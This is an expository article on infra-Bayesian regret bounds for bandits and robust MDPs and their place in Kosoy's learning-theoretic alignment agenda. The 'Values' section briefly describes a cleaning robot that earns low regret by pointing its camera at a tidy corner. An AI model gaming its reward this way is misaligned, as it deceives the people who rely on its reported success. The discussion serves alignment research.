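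The regret bound also depends on two geometric parameters. One of them, R, works like a condition number. The shift in the mean outcome needed to violate a model's equations by a given amount can be up to R times as large under one model or arm as under another, so a large R makes some errors hard to detect.

The other parameter, which Kosoy calls the sine, measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. When the angle is shallow, a solution can be very close to a possible outcome but much farther from any possible outcome that satisfies the equations. The sine is the smallest ratio of a solution's distance from the set of possible outcomes to its distance from those that satisfy the equations. Suppose the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and the solutions form a line. If the line passes 0.6 from the centre, the sine is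 at least 0.8. If it passes 0.99 from the centre, Kosoy's lower bound on the sine is 0.14. If the line is tangent to the disc, the sine is zero.

Kosoy reports that her thesis contains examples whose lower bounds rule out any power-law bound that doesn't depend on R or the sine, so these parameters aren't just artefacts of the proof. In many natural cases, though, they don't weaken the bound much. For example, when a credal set fixes the probabilities of *k* logically independent events, the sine is at least 1/*k*.

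### From quadratic to linear dependence on dimension

In the journal version of July 2025, Kosoy's bound on the regret of IUCB is

Õ(Z²·R·W^(5/6)·√T / sine),

plus a term that doesn't grow with T except through logarithms. (The tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors.) The number of arms does not appear, because only arms that are best for some model matter. For ordinary linear bandits in D dimensions the bound is of order D²√T, although the best possible rate is D√T up to logarithms.

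Appel and Kosoy removed the extra factor with their general theorem. They showed that for small ε the fuzzy DEC of this class is at most

16·(1/sine + 1)·R·√(WZ)·ε·ln(1/ε).

The proof considers an agent that draws a model at random and plays its best action, and shows that in Z dimensions models can surprise such an agent in only a limited number of ways. The class has a covering dimension of at most 2Z, so the estimator's inaccuracy bound is of order Z·ln T. The fuzzy DEC and the estimator therefore each contribute a factor of √Z to the regret, which is

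Õ(Z·(1/sine + 1)·R·√(WT)).

The dependence on W may also have improved, depending on which version of the older result one compares against. Appel and Kosoy cite the 2024 version and quote its bound with √W, but the journal version has W^(5/6). Kosoy doesn't know whether a bound must depend on W at all.

In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor chooses drug doses each month for a patient with three possible symptoms. Studies predict two of the symptoms, except for five unknown parameters specific to the patient, and the third symptom is unpredictable. Kosoy calculates that Z = 10, W = 5, the sine is 1 and R is at most 12. Without constants and logarithms, Appel and Kosoy's bound is then about 537√T, and the bound in Kosoy's journal version is about 4,590√T. But when rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over T rounds is at most T, and 537√T is larger than T for the first 288,000 months. The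 theorem therefore establishes how regret scales but gives no useful guarantee for this patient.

The newer bound is also narrower in one respect, because Appel and Kosoy assume finite sets of actions and observations. The doctor would therefore have to round doses to a grid, but the grid can be as fine as the doctor likes, since the bound does not depend on the number of actions.

### Robust Markov decision processes

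In a robust Markov decision process (RMDP), each state-action pair has a credal set over the next reward and state, and these sets may differ between steps of an episode. Below, H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions.

Each episode again counts as one round, in which the agent commits to a policy that assigns a probability to every action in every state at every step. A model's credal set for a policy contains every distribution over trajectories (sequences of states, actions and rewards) that nature could produce by picking from the RMDP's credal sets at each step. An RMDP is equivalent to a zero-sum game in which the second player chooses the distributions, so the games Tian and colleagues studied are a special case.

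The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the total over an episode could exceed 1. Appel and Kosoy require each model to be 1-bounded, which means that nature has some permitted behaviour that keeps the expected remaining reward at or below 1 from every point in the episode, whatever the policy. Nature doesn't have to behave that way, so an agent may well collect more.

The class of all 1-bounded RMDPs is too large for the estimator, because convex sets of distributions can have infinitely many kinds of shape. Appel and Kosoy get around this by replacing each RMDP with a simpler surrogate. For each step and state, the surrogate recommends one action and makes a single claim about it,

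E[*r* + *f*(*s*′)] ≥ *c*,

where *r* is the next reward, *s*′ is the next state, *f* assigns each state a number between 0 and 1, and *c* is a constant. It allows any outcome at all after the other actions. Since one inequality defines a half-space, Appel and Kosoy call these models "partial halfspace RMDPs".

The surrogate takes its recommendations from the RMDP's best policy. In the surrogate, *f*(*s*′) is the reward that this policy guarantees from the next state onward, and *c* is the reward it guarantees from the current state. Suppose the best action in some state gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 0.8 with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and otherwise to a state worth 0.2. The guaranteed value is 0.5·0.8 + 0.5·0.2 = 0.5. The surrogate keeps only the claim that the expected reward plus future value is at least 0.5. It discards the upper limit of 0.7 and all the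 RMDP's information about other actions.

If the original RMDP is true, so is its surrogate, because its claims are weaker. The two also have the same maximin value. An agent with low regret on every surrogate therefore has low regret on every 1-bounded RMDP. Each surrogate needs only about S + 1 numbers and one recommended action per step and state, so estimating it takes a feasible amount of data. A specialised version of the betting market achieves an inaccuracy bound of order HS², up to logarithms, and an optimism bound of order H√T.

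For the fuzzy DEC, Appel and Kosoy measure the estimate's error step by step along the trajectory. They first bound the penalized version of the coefficient by 2(HSA + 1)/γ. Adding γε² and choosing the best γ gives

dec_ε ≤ 2·√(2(HSA + 1))·ε.

With ε of order √(HS²/T), multiplying by T gives a regret of

Õ(H·√(S³AT)).

Tian and colleagues' bound is Õ(H²·(SA)^(1/3)·T^(2/3)). One of its factors of H arises because they do not assume 1-boundedness, so a fair comparison removes it. The new bound grows more slowly with T but much faster with the number of states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A. With 4 actions, that threshold is 312,500 episodes for 5 states and 40 million for 10 states.

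### The cost of computation

None of these results comes with an efficient algorithm. Kosoy's analysis of IUCB does not cover computational complexity, and each cycle searches all surviving models and arms for the most optimistic combination. The RMDP algorithm is less efficient still, because its market has a separate bettor for each possible claim about each step, state and action, and the number of claims grows exponentially with the number of states. For 5 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, Appel and Kosoy's choice of grid gives more than 10²⁵ bettors.

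Choosing the policy is also hard. The proof that the fuzzy DEC is small relies on a policy that explores each state according to how often the policy itself will reach it. Appel and Kosoy use a fixed-point theorem to show that such a policy exists, but the theorem doesn't provide a fast way to find one.

Their June 2025 preprint left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T, with a coefficient polynomial in H, S and A. It cites a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum games that has √T regret, but that algorithm has to observe the opponent's actions. In an RMDP this would mean seeing which distribution nature chose, and the agent sees only the resulting state and reward.

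## What the bounds contribute to the learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy studies regret bounds as part of the learning-theoretic agenda, her research programme for AI alignment. The programme aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. She explained the reasoning and listed open problems in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023).

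### From alignment to regret bounds

Kosoy first argues that a theory is needed because experiments on existing systems cannot show by themselves how a different architecture or a far more capable system will behave. Researchers could use a mathematical model of an agent to prove that a design is aligned within the model, but they would then have to check that the model's assumptions hold in reality. Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where a security proof doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. She also argues that the theory must cover every basic feature of agency, because an AI that lacks one is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, and an AI that has one for reasons nobody understands is probably misaligned.

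Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which has a prior over all computable environments, gives simpler ones more weight and maximizes expected reward. AIXI does as well as possible on average over its prior, but this guarantees nothing about any particular environment, and a real agent operates in only one. Kosoy therefore wants guarantees for each environment separately. In her definition, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. A regret bound then shows which facts an agent can learn and how much experience it needs. For example, if an AI is supposed to learn what people value, its designers need to know whether it can do so in a practical amount of time.

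Ordinary regret bounds assume realizability, which is unrealistic for an agent in the physical world. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) adds that, because of "no-free-lunch" theorems, a learner cannot treat every environment as possible. Infra-Bayesianism is one of several remedies Kosoy lists. Another is to study what simple priors already achieve. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that a version of AIXI's predictor learns that every second bit of a sequence is 1, even if the other bits follow no computable rule. When Kosoy wrote, it was an open problem whether the result also holds when the predictable bits are random with fixed odds.

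### The problem list of 2023

When Kosoy's analysis of linear bandits was still unpublished, she named four ways to extend it. One was to cover full reinforcement learning, ideally with a result that included Tian and colleagues' bound for games as a special case. Appel and Kosoy have largely done this for episodic problems with finitely many states, although their algorithm is not efficient. Their theorem doesn't cover agents that never get a reset or that see only part of the current state. For such agents, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* presents a theorem by Kosoy that gives no rate. It covers hypotheses with finitely many hidden states and requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever nature does.

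Another remaining obstacle is what Kosoy calls password guessing games. An agent has to enter an *n*-bit password, and a wrong entry sends it back to the start. The game has a short description, and the agent is never many steps from the reward, but finding the password takes on the order of 2^*n* attempts. Kosoy would like regret to depend on how complicated an environment is to describe, but this game rules out the simplest such bound. The bound for robust Markov decision processes (RMDPs) is consistent with this example because it grows with the number of states, and the game has about 2^*n* states.

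Kosoy also wanted an infra-Bayesian version of the eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced. Roughly, it measures how many times in a row a new action can surprise a learner whose hypothesis fits everything it has seen. A low eluder dimension leads to a good regret bound, but a high one doesn't mean that learning is hard. The fuzzy DEC serves a similar purpose and also gives a lower bound, which can be used to show that some classes are not power-law learnable. However, it is a function of the scale ε instead of a single number, researchers have to work it out separately for each class, and its upper and lower bounds are far apart.

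Kosoy has since extended the work on prediction in *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025). Each hypothesis there assigns every input a set of permitted labels, much as a programming language's grammar limits which symbol can come next. The learner also predicts a set, and makes a mistake if that set omits the label that occurs or includes one that the true hypothesis forbids. Kosoy proved that when there are finitely many labels, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds stays bounded, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or equals N. Ordinary online learning has no √N case. In the bounded case, the tightest bound that holds for all N is the ambiguous Littlestone dimension, which Kosoy defines in the paper.

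One of her examples shows how the √N case arises. The true hypothesis permits only the label 1 for one secret input, and both 0 and 1 for every other input. A learner that predicts both labels at the secret input is making a mistake, but nothing it sees will reveal this. The learner can instead predict both labels until an input has come up 100 times without a 0, and then predict only 1 until a 0 appears. Over 10,000 rounds, it makes at most 100 mistakes at the secret input and at most one at each other input that comes up more than 100 times. There are fewer than 100 such inputs.

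The paper assumes that the hypothesis class contains a true hypothesis, and it measures prediction accuracy, with no rewards. Kosoy's list of future steps includes hypotheses that predict sets of probability distributions. She also reports that the classical methods did not seem to apply in early attempts to drop the assumption of a true hypothesis.

Computational complexity was also on the 2023 list. Kosoy has said that robust linear bandits lacked an efficient algorithm probably because nobody had got around to the problem, not because it is very difficult. She and Pathak took up the computational question in their 2026 paper on robust bandits.

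Finally, Kosoy proposed moving from credal sets to the more general sets of infra-Bayesian theory, which the 2025 theorem does not do. The more general sets would help when a model is nearly true. In agnostic reinforcement learning, the regret bound has an extra term proportional to T and to the distance between the environment and the nearest hypothesis. Kosoy showed how to express such guarantees in infra-Bayesian terms, but her construction needs the more general sets. With credal sets alone, a designer has to widen each model until it is exactly true.

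### A toy test and a link to logical induction

Kosoy describes her linear bandit result as a toy test of whether infra-Bayesianism is statistically intractable, meaning that an agent would need an infeasible amount of data. The result shows that it is statistically tractable in that setting. She leaves open whether linear methods, or methods derived from them, will have a place in the final theory.

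She finds the 2025 algorithm more remarkable because it connects infra-Bayesianism to logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats these probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

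Appel and Kosoy cite logical induction as one inspiration for their estimator. Both constructions set prices so that the traders collectively make essentially no profit, whatever happens. This rules out lasting errors, because some trader would grow rich from them. In both, a trader can also specialize in one regularity and bet on nothing else, which lets the markets use partial knowledge.

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists four gaps in logical induction: it deals with beliefs but not with achieving goals, has no useful rates of convergence, doesn't address computational complexity, and doesn't use what it learns to improve its own learning. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm leaves the last two gaps open but fills the first two in its own setting, because its decision rule turns the market's predictions into actions and its error bounds hold for any finite number of rounds.

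The bettors in the 2025 market also bet on observations, not on mathematics. Infra-Bayesianism and logical induction both came out of work on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of computations an agent has not carried out. Kosoy takes the connection between them as a sign that the research is on the right path, but she thinks a fuller treatment of logical uncertainty needs metacognition. A metacognitive agent could choose programs to run as well as actions to take in the world, and would learn about computation from the programs' outputs.

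### Matolcsi's criticisms

David Matolcsi wrote *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* in early 2023, during a fellowship in which Kosoy mentored him. He also wrote a less technical and more critical review. Both came before Kosoy's linear bandit paper and the 2025 theorem. His complaint that infra-Bayesianism had many definitions but few proved advantages for its agents is now partly out of date, because the theory has explicit learning rates for two families of problems. He also doubted that real AI systems will resemble ideal agents closely enough for this kind of mathematics to help, and the theorems do not affect that doubt. Kosoy thinks researchers need a theory of agents before they can be confident about which approaches to alignment are promising.

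Matolcsi did find an advantage over classical theory. Suppose the bad observation occurs in exactly those rounds whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1). No classical hypothesis with finitely many states describes this sequence, so an agent can have low regret on all such hypotheses and still play badly when it sees the pattern, as with bandits and the alternating sequence. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe just part of the pattern, by ruling out bad observations in rounds divisible by 4 or 9 and allowing anything in other rounds. Under this hypothesis, bad observations could occur in about 67 per cent of rounds, and the square-free pattern has them in about 61 per cent. If the pattern led the agent into a serious mistake every round, those mistakes would hurt it more than bad observations in the other 6 per cent of rounds would. An agent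 with low regret on this hypothesis therefore can't have that weakness.

It is difficult to find a class of hypotheses that captures enough of the real world and still fits inside an agent. Matolcsi doubted that theorists could say much about this. Kosoy replied that a rich but tractable prior is a natural assumption, because deep learning shows that simple algorithms can work across many domains. The 2025 theorem takes the class as given, so it doesn't settle the matter.

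Matolcsi's hot stove example shows a weakness in the benchmark. An agent has learned that a stove burns its hand and assumes the worst about everything else. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, which together are worth more to it than avoiding a burn. The agent is now doing better than its model guarantees, so it could touch the stove and still have no regret.

Kosoy first answered that an agent has to explore, and that early chemists may also have looked foolish. When Matolcsi objected that this agent had already been burned many times, Kosoy agreed that a regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove. But she expected a natural algorithm to touch it only if some plausible hypothesis favoured doing so. She proposed a stricter standard, under which the agent's behaviour would converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis. She then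 withdrew it because two true hypotheses can have no optimal policy in common.

The 2025 theorem uses the same benchmark, so it doesn't solve this problem. Its decision rule can even be indifferent between touching the stove and leaving it alone. If the estimated rewards of both actions exceed the maximin value of every surviving model, the opponent in the fuzzy DEC does best by giving every model a weight of zero, so both actions attain the minimum. Such ties may be uncommon with the market estimator, whose pessimist pulls estimates down towards what the models guarantee. A designer could also break ties in favour of the higher estimate.

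### Worst-case bounds without a prior

Kosoy points out that her linear bandit bound isn't Bayesian in any meaningful sense. It holds for the worst model in the class and involves no prior, which is why she put "imprecise" in the title instead of "infra-Bayesian". The 2025 bound isn't Bayesian either. An average can't exceed the largest value, so these bounds also limit average regret under any prior over the class. But they lack the benefits of a good prior, such as faster learning when the truth is simple. The bettors' starting wealth could represent a prior, but Appel and Kosoy divide it equally among the models, and their decision rule guards against every surviving model alike.

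### Irreversible mistakes

Learning theorists call an action with permanent consequences a trap. Suppose that in one environment, choosing A on the first move brings the highest reward forever and choosing B brings the lowest, and that in another environment the rewards are reversed. No agent can have low regret in both. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats traps as a separate problem from nonrealizability. One of its proposals is to start from actions known to be safe, use them to discover other safe actions, and compare the agent only with policies it could have discovered this way.

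Appel and Kosoy's framework excludes traps because a model's credal sets are the same on every round, so no action can lower what the model guarantees later. Mistakes can still have lasting effects within those limits. For example, a household robot's owners may become less helpful after it breaks a cup, as long as their behaviour stays within the true model's sets. But a robot that falls downstairs and never works again violates the assumption that the sets stay the same.

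### An experiment on the cost of caution

Aryal and colleagues (2026) tested a small infra-Bayesian agent on a problem with a rare catastrophe. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, but not in a "safe" one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1000. The agent has the same choices after a catastrophe, so this isn't a trap in Kosoy's sense, though Aryal and colleagues call it one.

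All the agents had the same prior over which arm gave more reward. The Bayesian agents also had a prior probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent did not, and judged each arm by the worse of the two cases. The table compares the infra-Bayesian agent with "greedy" Bayesian agents, which always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
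|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior. Its advantage was that it didn't need the right prior, and the size of that advantage depends on how wrong a Bayesian agent's prior is. In mostly safe worlds, its caution lost it a lot of reward. The arms differ by 0.4 in expected reward, so a regret of 40 is equivalent to pulling the worse arm 100 times.

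This agent does not implement the 2025 algorithm. It has no betting market and doesn't use the fuzzy DEC, and the paper doesn't cite Appel and Kosoy's theorem. Aryal and colleagues describe their own regret bounds as linear, and they measure regret against the best policy for the true world. The cautious agent would have almost no regret, even in a safe world, if regret were measured against the maximin value of a model that leaves the risk open, because the most an agent can guarantee under such a model is 0.3 a round.

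An agent built on the 2025 theorem might be less cautious. If its class contained separate models for safe and risky worlds, it would have to use the higher-reward arm in the safe worlds to keep its regret low there. It would need to pull that arm often enough to find out whether it was safe, risking the catastrophe each time. The theorem also requires rewards between 0 and 1, so rewards that run from −1000 to 1 would have to be rescaled, which would make the bound about a thousand times larger in the original units.

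### Values

The bounds don't address what an AI values. Appel and Kosoy's agent is given a reward function over its actions and observations. A cleaning robot whose reward depends on camera images of a tidy room could achieve low regret by pointing the camera at a tidy corner.

People care about many things that they never observe, such as how many people have malaria, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats rewards that depend on such things as a separate problem. Kosoy proposes defining rewards over the hidden states of a partly specified model of the world. Learning is harder in that setting, and ruling out traps is no longer enough to make it possible. Her hypothesized alignment protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, is meant to make an AI reliably learn its user's values and act on them. It relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a branch of the theory that the regret bounds do not cover.
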